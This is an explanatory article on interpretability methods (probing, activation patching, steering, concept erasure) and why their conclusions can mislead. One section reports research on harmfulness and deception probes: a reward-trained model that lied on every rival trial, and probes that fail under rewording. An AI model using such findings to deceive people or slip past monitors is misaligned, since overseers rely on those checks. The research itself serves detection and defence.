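# When edits to a neural network's hidden states mislead: probes, concept erasure, patching and distribution shift

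## What an edit to a hidden state is supposed to show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of where trained neural networks hold information and which internal quantities produce a given behaviour. Much of the work consists of experiments in which a researcher interrupts a network partway through an input, changes some of the values it has computed, lets the computation continue, and compares the result with that of an unedited run. If changing the values associated with whether a subject is singular or plural turns "is" into "are", the researcher may conclude that the network uses grammatical number to choose the verb form. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes one edit of this kind, activation patching, as the field's primary tool.

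The researcher observes how a network behaves after its hidden state is edited, then goes beyond that observation to draw a conclusion about the unedited network.

### Hidden states, directions and probes

A neural network computes in stages called layers. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token position. The hidden state at a given layer and position is that list treated as a vector, meaning a point in a space with one axis per number.

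Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to the existing list instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and every later layer takes its input from it. Information that one layer adds therefore stays available until a later layer cancels it. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

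A single entry of a hidden state need not mean anything because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. So researchers look for concepts along directions, which may combine all the entries. A direction is a vector u of length 1, and the dot product h·u (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how far a state h extends along it. In an invented network whose states have two entries, the state after "The manager" is h = (4, 2), and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) goes with singular subjects. The reading along u is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. After "The managers" the state is s = (−3, 1), and the reading is −1.

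To find such a direction, researchers usually train a probe, a classifier that predicts some linguistic property from a model's representations (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). The linear version comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Their probe computes softmax(Wh + b) from the hidden state h. The matrix W and the offsets b give each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference between the two rows of W affects the decision, and that difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction. Training changes only W and b, not the network. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers and use them to test whether a given part of the model contains information about some factor.

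Two of their results show how little a good probe score implies. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 0.94 near the input to 0.31 near the output, although no layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it. The probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the information, not how much there is. They also probed a network for handwritten digits before any training. Its random layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%, even though the network had not learned to use the digit's identity. A probe can also learn the task through its own weights. Probe selectivity accounts for this by subtracting accuracy on a matched task with random labels from accuracy on the real property.

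### Three ways to change a state

Projection removes whatever a state has along a direction:

h − (h·u)u = (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The new reading along u is zero, and the same operation gives zero for "The managers", so a probe that uses only the reading along u can no longer tell the two apart. This is the simplest form of erasure, an edit meant to make a concept unpredictable from the hidden state. But zero may not be neutral. The original readings are 4 and −1, with a midpoint of 1.5, so zero lies on the plural side. If later layers treat anything below 1.5 as plural, the edit makes "are" more likely, even though the researcher meant to remove grammatical number, not change it to plural.

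The same difficulty affects ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation to see what the network loses. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally do not consider zero a principled replacement unless it is the component's default value. They can instead use the activation's average over a sample of text or its value on another input.

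Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. Mueller illustrates it with the inputs "The manager" and "The managers". The researcher runs the network on "The managers" and stores one component's activation. She then runs it on "The manager" and records the difference between the scores of "are" and "is". Finally, she runs "The manager" again with the stored activation in place of the original and measures how much the difference changes. That change is the component's indirect effect, the part of the input's influence on the output that passes through the component.

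In the toy network, whole-state patching turns (4, 2) into (−3, 1). Subspace patching copies only the part along chosen directions:

h − (h·u)u + (s·u)u = (1.6, −1.2) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1, −2)

The reading is now −1, as it was after "The managers", while the part of the state at right angles to u is the same as it was after "The manager". A whole-state patch copies everything that differs between the runs at that position, so it cannot isolate grammatical number. A subspace patch changes less, but the state it produces here, (1, −2), occurred in neither run.

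Steering adds a scaled vector to the state, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. With v = u and α = −8, the state becomes (−0.8, −4.4) and the reading becomes −4, well past the −1 that a real plural produced. Nothing in the formula keeps the result within the range of ordinary states. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability, accept that if the output varies with α, then v can be used to control behaviour. But they deny that this makes v a variable the network computes with, because v may mix several concepts and other vectors may have the same effect.

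### Four assumptions

To conclude that a network uses a concept because an edit changed its output, a researcher has to assume that the edited direction represents the concept and not something correlated with it. The researcher also has to assume that the edit changes that concept and nothing else, that the network could reach the edited state without the edit, and that the output changed through the route the network normally uses. The experiment can still come out as predicted if any of these assumptions is false.

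A technician believes that the controller in a central-heating system starts the boiler when the living room is cold. In the control box she finds a wire whose voltage drops whenever the room cools. She forces the voltage down, and the boiler starts.

A probe can pick up the wrong property when two properties occur together in its training data. Suppose the voltage on a wire in a heating controller predicts the room's temperature, but the wire comes from a sensor on the outside wall. The prediction works because the room and the garden turn cold on the same days, yet the controller responds only to the weather. Joshi and colleagues give the example of honesty and formality. If the honest texts in a data set are also the formal ones, a direction that separates them from the rest could represent either property. Deciding between the two requires texts that are honest but informal, or formal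 but dishonest, just as testing the wire requires a warm room on a freezing day.

Or the wire might carry both the room's temperature and the hot-water tank's. The technician has then lowered both readings, and the boiler starts in order to heat the tank. Directions in a hidden state can overlap similarly. Suppose a second concept in the toy network lies along w = (1, 0). Projecting out u was meant to change only grammatical number, but it also moved the reading along w from 4 to 1.6. Researchers call how fully an edit changes its target completeness and how little it changes other properties intervention selectivity, and an edit can do well on one and badly on the other.

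The size of the change matters too. If the technician forces the voltage down to a level that would correspond to −60 °C, the controller may apply a fault rule that runs the boiler on any impossible reading to keep the pipes from freezing. An absurdly high voltage would also have started the boiler. She has therefore learned something about the fault rule, but not how the controller responds to a chilly room. A neural network has no such rule written into it, but its training shaped how later layers handle the states that training inputs produced. Their response to an off-distribution state, one unlike any that ordinary inputs produce, is an unplanned side effect of that training.

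An effect produced through the wrong route is harder to notice. Suppose the voltage is typical of a cold morning and the controller normally uses a second sensor in the hall. A safety relay compares the two sensors and starts the boiler if they differ by more than five degrees. On a real cold morning, both readings fall together and the relay stays open. When the technician lowers only one of them, the relay, which has no role in everyday heating, closes and starts the boiler. The edited wire looks normal when inspected by itself, because only its mismatch with the other sensor is unusual. A route that ordinary inputs leave inactive but an edit can activate is a hidden pathway. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims, lists the corresponding condition for activation patching as pathway exclusivity, which requires that the patch not activate dormant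 parallel circuits.

The technician sees the same result in each of these houses, so neither repeating the test nor getting a larger effect would tell her which house she is in. She needs a different experiment, designed to check for a particular failure. If the boiler had stayed off, that would not have settled the question the other way, because a second sensor might have been enough to keep it off. Mueller argues that experiments of this type systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect.

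### Presence, effect and use

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Joshi and colleagues apply to interpretability. The first level, association, is about which things occur together in a system we only observe. The second, intervention, is about what happens when we change something. The third, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself justify a claim at the next.

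Probing measures association. In an invented example, a probe on layer 12 predicts the sentiment of a text with 92% accuracy. This would show that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or that anything downstream depends on it.

Patching, ablation and steering are interventions. Suppose a researcher patches one attention head (a component that moves information between positions), and the network then completes a sentence with a different name. She can conclude that intervening on this head changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that the head is *the* mechanism, because other routes could produce the same behaviour. The result also may not hold for other prompts. Joshi and colleagues caution that all such edits also change how the rest of the network processes the edited variable. The measured effect may therefore reflect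 where the patch came from or how strongly the researcher applied it.

In their counterfactual example, a model has completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have produced on that run if layer 5 had held the state it holds for "The Colosseum is in". Following Pearl, they require three steps to answer this: infer from the actual run whatever else determined its outcome, change the state, and compute the result with those other factors held fixed. They argue that standard patching carries out only the second step.

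The four assumptions are still needed to draw conclusions about a concept, even though a network's workings are open to inspection. Mueller describes neural networks as complete causal graphs that fully explain how an input becomes an output. With the weights fixed and no random sampling, a rerun with the other state in layer 5 shows exactly what the model would have produced. But it doesn't show whether swapping the vectors changed the location and nothing else.

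Three claims need to be treated separately. The first, that a hidden state contains information about a concept, is about association. The second, that a particular edit changes the output, is about intervention. The third, that the network normally uses the concept, is a general claim about unedited runs, and even a sound counterfactual covers only one run. Joshi and colleagues are not quite consistent about what counterfactual evidence supports. In their Eiffel Tower example, they deny that it supports "layer 5 encodes location", but when they grade the wording of published papers, they place "encodes" and "computes" at the counterfactual level. The stricter view in the example is better, because a claim about what a layer encodes covers inputs that nobody has tested.

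That grading exercise covered 185 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of them, a reader could take the wording as stronger than the method allowed. The most common case was a patching result described with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure drops to 47.0% if phrases that may just be convention are excused. Language models did most of the annotation, and agreement among the seven that repeated it was only moderate. The figure measures how researchers write, and many of the underlying experiments may be sound.

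Lin and Liu had one coder check whether ten hand-picked papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, six discussed them partially, and four did not state them explicitly. An extension to 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from abstracts and bibliographic details, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has one.

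## Probes that succeed on meaningless labels

If a probe's accuracy depends little on the concept, an edit along the probe's direction targets the wrong thing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that a probe can score above 90% on meaningless labels.

### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, past-tense verb or adverb. The hidden states came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer. Its lowest layer gives each word the same vector in every sentence, and two higher layers add information from the surrounding text.

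They then built a control task. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Cat" might become an adverb and "dog" a preposition. They drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in real text. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same hidden states, once with the real tags and once with the random ones.

A probe trained on real tags can generalise to new words. If ELMo places nouns in one region of the space, a probe that has learned from "cat" and "table" will probably get "dog" right. But the random tag of "cat" carries no information about the random tag of "dog", and neither does the rest of the sentence. The probe has to identify the word from its hidden state, then output the tag that word had in training, so it can only guess the tags of words it wasn't trained on.

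The table gives both accuracies for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent, and their difference, which is the probe's selectivity. The multilayer probes have one or two intermediate layers, which let them learn nonlinear rules.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One intermediate layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two intermediate layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.1 |
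| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One intermediate layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two intermediate layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.5 |

(The paper prints 4.2 and 15.4 for the two-layer probes, presumably because of rounding.)

The linear probe and the large one-layer probe differ in accuracy by a tenth of a point on real tags but by more than 21 points on random tags. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the one-layer probe has over a million, which gives it far more room to store a tag for each word.

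The large probe may well have used grammatical information to learn the real tags, so a selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that only 4.5 points of its accuracy reflect grammar. But it could also have scored nearly as well by recalling each word's usual tag, so 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Cutting the intermediate layer to 10 units left accuracy almost unchanged and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not help here. At a rate of 0.4, the one-layer probe's selectivity fell to 4.1.

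The large probe also often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the large probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them itself. If they are right, a large enough probe can construct a category that the network does not represent.

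Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second, which suggests that the first represents parts of speech better. But the probe was more selective on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). One explanation is that the probe relied on word identity in the first layer, where it is easier to recover. An untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of only 20.6.

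### Tense that the network had no use for

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making a property useless during training and then probing for it.

Their networks performed natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. MultiNLI, a standard data set for this task, has 392,702 training pairs. They selected 69,652 pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense is constant in this subset, so it cannot help a network choose among the three answers. They trained one network on the subset and another on an equally large random sample of the full data set. They then froze both networks and trained a probe on each one's sentence vectors to predict tense, using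 new sentences in both the past and the present.

The probe reached 82.79% accuracy on the network that had seen only the past tense and 82.93% on the network that had seen a mixture. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. The same design gave 78.81% and 79.53% for whether the subject was singular or plural, and 75.48% and 76.11% for the object.

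Ravichander and colleagues kept the words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences out of its test sentences. This rules out recall of individual words, which might otherwise be a concern because the probe had an intermediate layer of 200 units. Their argument also rests on comparing two networks with the same type of probe, so anything the probe contributed by itself affected both figures.

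Much of the tense information came from the word vectors. Both networks started from GloVe, a set of vectors already trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full data set with random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Without GloVe, accuracy was still similar for the past-tense network (63.07%) and the mixed one (63.75%).

They also built an artificial task with strings of the letters a, b and c, in which the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half the strings, in a position that didn't affect the answer. Probes with 10 units and probes with 1,000 both detected the c well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this useless information.

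The automatic rule for finding past-tense verbs agreed with the labels in the probing data only 89% of the time, so some pairs in other tenses probably remained in the subset. Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers. The results show that a probe gets about the same score whether or not tense could have been useful, but they do not show that the network trained on the mixture ignored tense.

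The random-tag and tense results need different remedies. ELMo's vectors encode the identity of each word but not its random tag, so the probe learns which tag goes with each word during its own training. Using a smaller probe, or subtracting its accuracy on random tags, can correct for this. Neither would change the tense result, because the sentence vectors did encode tense, even though the task did not require it, and a selective probe would correctly find it.

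*Refit the Probe* (2026) includes control probes trained on shuffled labels for a task called Parity, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their mean accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%. Selectivity is about 50 points, close to the maximum for two equally common labels. Memorisation by the probe cannot explain this result, but the network may still not use the information the probe found.

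### Does the size of the probe matter?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be simple. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag T and a hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before one sees the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information the hidden state holds about the tag. No probe can leave less uncertainty than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on this information. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, and a probe on BERT, a transformer language model, reduced it to 0.23 bits. The hidden state therefore held at least 3.38 bits, subject to sampling error. A better probe can only raise the bound, so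 on this definition one should use the best probe available, and it makes no sense to ask whether the representation contains the structure or the probe has learned the task.

They also object to the control task itself. It gives each word a single tag, which removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the task is therefore a lookup table with no learned weights. Choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although knowing individual words is part of knowing a language. They are not persuaded by the errors on names like "Environmental Systems Co." either, since the large probe made fewer errors overall.

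The prompting-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags, although another test had indicated that the probe learned little by itself. The hidden state contains the word's identity, so accuracy on random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe.

Pimentel and colleagues prefer to compare the hidden state with a vector for the same word that ignores context. In English, these context-free vectors left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech and BERT left 0.23, a difference of 4.4% of the total uncertainty. BERT did better than the context-free vectors in only five of eleven languages. This control also makes a high probing score look less impressive, because most of the information about a word's part of speech is in the word itself.

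Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their definition. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, the states determine the sentence and must contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the text does, which we know before training any probe. The states and the text differ in how easily a later computation can extract that information, as in Alain and Bengio's image classifier, and Pimentel and colleagues concede that they have no measure of this. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the extreme case of a language model that learns to write captions from the output of a frozen image network. Such a model is technically a very large probe, but nobody would conclude from its fluent captions that the image network represents English.

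Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to predict labels from hidden states. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can train a probe and send him its weights, along with the information he needs to correct its predictions. The effort is the total length of this message. A probe that learns a simple rule takes fewer bits to send than one that fits arbitrary labels.

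In a second version, Alice never sends the weights. She sends a small part of the tags uncompressed, they both train identical probes on it, and she uses her probe's predictions to compress the next part. They retrain after each part. The message is short if a probe can learn the pattern from few examples.

With a two-layer probe on ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, a selectivity of −2.6. When the message included the probe, it took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. On the first contextual layer, it took 85 and 470 kilobits. The method also removes units the probe does not need. On the lowest layer, it kept 33 and 49 units in the probe's two intermediate layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

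Voita and Titov call accuracy "wrong" for eight of ten probe designs on the lowest layer, and message length correct for all ten. "Wrong" seems too harsh, because the higher score on random tags is accurate. At this layer, "love" has the same vector in every sentence, so no probe can tell whether it is a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes. The higher score just doesn't measure what researchers usually want to know.

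Message length lets researchers use large probes for measurement, because they no longer have to limit a probe's size by hand to expose memorisation. It also gives one definition of how easy a property is to extract. *Pareto Probing* (2020) has the same aim and reports accuracy and complexity together, on the grounds that either is easy to game alone. Size may matter even less for a monitor, which only has to detect something. For example, *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a small transformer among its probes for sabotage.

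None of these measures depends on the network's output, so none can show that the network uses the property. For example, the past-tense network's word vectors could already encode tense in a simple form, which would make the message short whether or not the network used tense. Message length also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in a data set, because their labels, and therefore their messages, are identical.

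### When the data set changes

The main difficulty for probes meant to detect harmful requests or lies in current language models is that other properties coincide with the one being probed for. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same sources, the probe for Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate. It detected only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench, two sets not used in its training. Across seven models and two training sets, the highest detection rate on either new set was 43.4%.

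With 0.5% accuracy, the probe did worse than guessing, putting almost every new prompt on the harmless side of its boundary. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so these accuracies cannot show whether the probe still scored those prompts higher than harmless ones. If it did, moving the boundary would recover some of the lost performance.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a simple classifier given only the words and short phrases in each prompt. It scored above 95% on most of the original data sets. This shows that vocabulary is enough to separate the classes, but not that the probes relied on it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines a similar text-only control with shuffled labels, which test for a different problem. Shuffling would probably not have revealed the problem with the harmfulness probes, because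 the pattern they found in their training data was real.

Rewritten prompts gave more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with AdvBench as the harmful class, was 20.6% accurate on the rewritten AdvBench prompts. That figure must be the share it called harmless, so it flagged about four in five. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probes had learned typical phrasing and trigger words, so they also flagged 40–80% of innocent prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

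*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the problem in a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model answers in a letter code that changes on every trial, so no letter stands for a particular bit. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe trained on these trials to predict the true bit therefore has exactly the same weights as one trained to predict the prescribed answer.

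The score here is AUROC, the probability that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other. A score of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed one. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards to play the game lied on every rival trial, and the truth probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on those trials. The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe scores 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had hidden or discarded the truth.

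The ally-trained probe had thus followed either the prescribed answer or the answer the model gave, and the two almost always coincided. Jayabahu notes that the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, so the different labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit outright, and the probe may be reading a copy of it that the model does not use.

Two linear probes can agree completely on the ally trials but give opposite results elsewhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained under one system prompt with one carried over from a different prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, a difference that further validation on ally trials would not have revealed.

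Probes for deception have shown similar weaknesses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known ones on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, and Jayabahu reports that these probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports tests of the same probes on harmless falsehoods: sarcasm, games in which the user asks for wrong answers, and deceptive lines that the model only had to recite or translate. The probes often raised false alarms, which suggests that they respond to false statements or to a style of writing even without any intent to deceive.

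Training probes on more varied data can partly fix this problem. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on Google's Gemma 3 models exceeded 0.96 on clean tests but became fragile when the data changed. After training on varied styles, they averaged 0.979–0.983 on styles they had not seen. The hidden states had already contained the information, but the narrow training set had not required the probes to use a version of it that carried over to other styles.

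Some probes still work when the data set changes. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a detector of factual errors trained on one question-answering data set mostly kept an AUROC of 0.72–0.88 on others. Results for negation conflict. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4–10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negation had no effect on its probes. The choice of layer may partly explain the difference.

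The strength of the evidence from a successful transfer depends on what changed between the data sets. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for lies on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Trained on lies about geography, the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have recognised the template. A test with lies in another format could expose this, whereas changing only the topic could not.

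## Removing grammar from BERT

One way to test whether a network uses a property that a probe finds in its hidden states is to remove the property and see what the network can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) call this *Amnesic Probing*. If a language model relies on parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse after an edit that makes parts of speech unrecoverable from its hidden states. If the predictions hardly change, the model probably did not rely on parts of speech.

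Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words. The version they used has hidden states with 768 entries. To predict a word, BERT compares the final hidden state at that position with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers edited the state just before this comparison. In their first experiments, the input included the word to be predicted, so the task was close to copying, and BERT got 94% of words right. When they masked the word, accuracy was 57%.

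### Erasure in rounds

The erasure method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It first trains a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states. The classifier's weights for each label define a direction, and INLP projects all of these directions out of every state, so the classifier gives the same scores whatever the input. A new classifier may still predict the property from other directions, so INLP trains one on the projected states, removes its directions too, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a classifier's accuracy came within one point of the majority rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

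A small example shows why one round may not be enough. Its four states come from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which presents a different eraser. The states (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the label +1, and the states (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the label −1. For each label, the first entry is 1 in one state and −1 in the other, so it can't predict the label by itself. But the second entry minus the first equals the label, so a linear classifier uses the direction (−1, 1).

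Projecting out that direction moves the +1 states to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the −1 states to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). A cut between 0.5 and 1.5 still classifies three of the four correctly, so INLP runs another round. That round removes the only remaining direction and turns every state into (0, 0). INLP has now erased both the label and the first entry, which was unrelated to the label.

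### Word prediction after erasure

Any large edit can harm a network, so Elazar and colleagues added a random-direction control, which removes the same number of directions as INLP but chooses them at random. They tested six properties, including dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. Fine part-of-speech tags separate, for example, singular from plural nouns, while coarse tags only separate broad classes such as nouns and verbs. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent when it could see the word.

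| Property | Labels | Directions removed | No edit | INLP | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 19 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

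The evidence that BERT uses a property is clearest for coarse parts of speech. Erasing them with INLP lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. A probe detected phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet erasing phrase boundaries slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network, although it may have used them earlier. When they masked the words and erased phrase boundaries from individual layers, erasure did the most damage in the middle layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample.

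Accuracy fell the most when dependency labels were removed, but this result is also the hardest to interpret. INLP removed 738 directions from states with only 768 entries, and accuracy fell by 87 points. Removing random directions instead lowered it by 82 points. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels are important for word prediction and attribute the damage largely to the specific information they removed. Their figures support this for coarse parts of speech. For dependency labels, both edits left BERT barely able to predict words, so the difference between 7% accuracy with INLP and 12% with random directions is weak evidence for their conclusion.

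They also broke down the coarse part-of-speech result by word class, this time with masked words. Accuracy on determiners, such as "the", fell from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. For nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. After the edit, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and" and "final" in place of "a". This is roughly what one would expect if the edit had removed parts of speech. English has so few determiners and conjunctions, though, that knowing a word is a determiner almost identifies it, so removing this tag also removes much of the information about which word it is.

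Hewitt and Liang's random tags make a poor control here. They depend only on the word, so erasing them removes the identity of the words that BERT has to predict. When Elazar and colleagues ran this control, accuracy fell faster than when they erased random directions, but more slowly than when they erased the real property.

### Giving the labels back

The control with random directions cannot show whether INLP also removed information that merely correlates with its target, as a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role. The second control in *Amnesic Probing* returns the correct label to the erased state. Elazar and colleagues attached 32 numbers to each state, using the same 32 for all words with the same label. They trained these numbers together with the word-prediction layer and kept the rest of BERT frozen. They took a recovery in accuracy as evidence that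 the missing label was enough to explain the earlier drop.

With the labels restored, accuracy was 97.26% for coarse parts of speech, 92.68% for fine ones and 73.78% for dependency labels. The first figure is higher than BERT's original 94.12% because the extra training itself raises accuracy. It added 3–4 points when nothing had been erased, so full recovery would be about 97–98%. Accuracy for dependency labels was more than 20 points below that, so INLP must have removed other information that the retrained layer could not replace.

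A recovery in accuracy is harder to interpret than a failure to recover. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may have removed unrelated properties even when accuracy returns, because the model can use the labels to make up for the loss. The retrained layer can also learn to use information that the original layer ignored.

A replication by Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, shows the size of this second effect. After they erased dependency labels with INLP, returning the labels and retraining raised accuracy from 5.92% to 87.06%. A label with 41 possible values cannot pick out one word from a vocabulary of thousands, so most of the information about the words' identity must still have been in the erased states, in a form the original layer could not use. Retraining on the erased states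 without the labels would show how much of the recovery is due to the labels.

With masked words, the control also gives BERT new information, because the correct part of speech of a hidden word is a clue to the word. Accuracy rose to 66.49%, above the 56.98% measured before any edit.

### Equal means

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) avoid repeated rounds by choosing a different direction. Their method, mean projection, computes the average state for each of two labels and projects out the difference between the averages. In the four-state example, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference lies along the second axis. Projecting it out leaves the first entry unchanged and gives both labels the same two states, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). For more than two labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues subtract the average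 of all other states from each label's average, then project out all the resulting directions together.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested the method on gender in GloVe word vectors. One projection made gender unpredictable for a linear classifier, while INLP needed 10–15 projections. Ravfogel and colleagues had concluded from their own results that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in these vectors. That estimate reflects how INLP chooses directions more than how the vectors represent gender. INLP's classifier depends mainly on the states nearest the boundary between the classes, so projecting out its direction can leave the class averages far apart. An average uses every state, although a few extreme states can shift it away from the others.

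The extra projections also had effects unrelated to gender. INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found no such gain after mean projection alone, but got the same improvement by adding random projections, so it did not come from removing gender.

A theorem by Belrose and colleagues explains why equalising the averages is enough. It compares linear predictors, with scores Ah + b, to constant predictors, which give the same scores for every state. Every label has the same mean state if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss, such as the log loss used to train most classifiers. An equivalent condition is that no entry of the state covaries with any label.

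One half of the proof uses the convexity of the loss, which means that the loss at an average is never greater than the average of the losses. Replacing each state with the mean for its label therefore cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss. If all the means are equal, this replacement makes every state the same, so the predictor's output is constant. Some constant thus does at least as well as any linear predictor.

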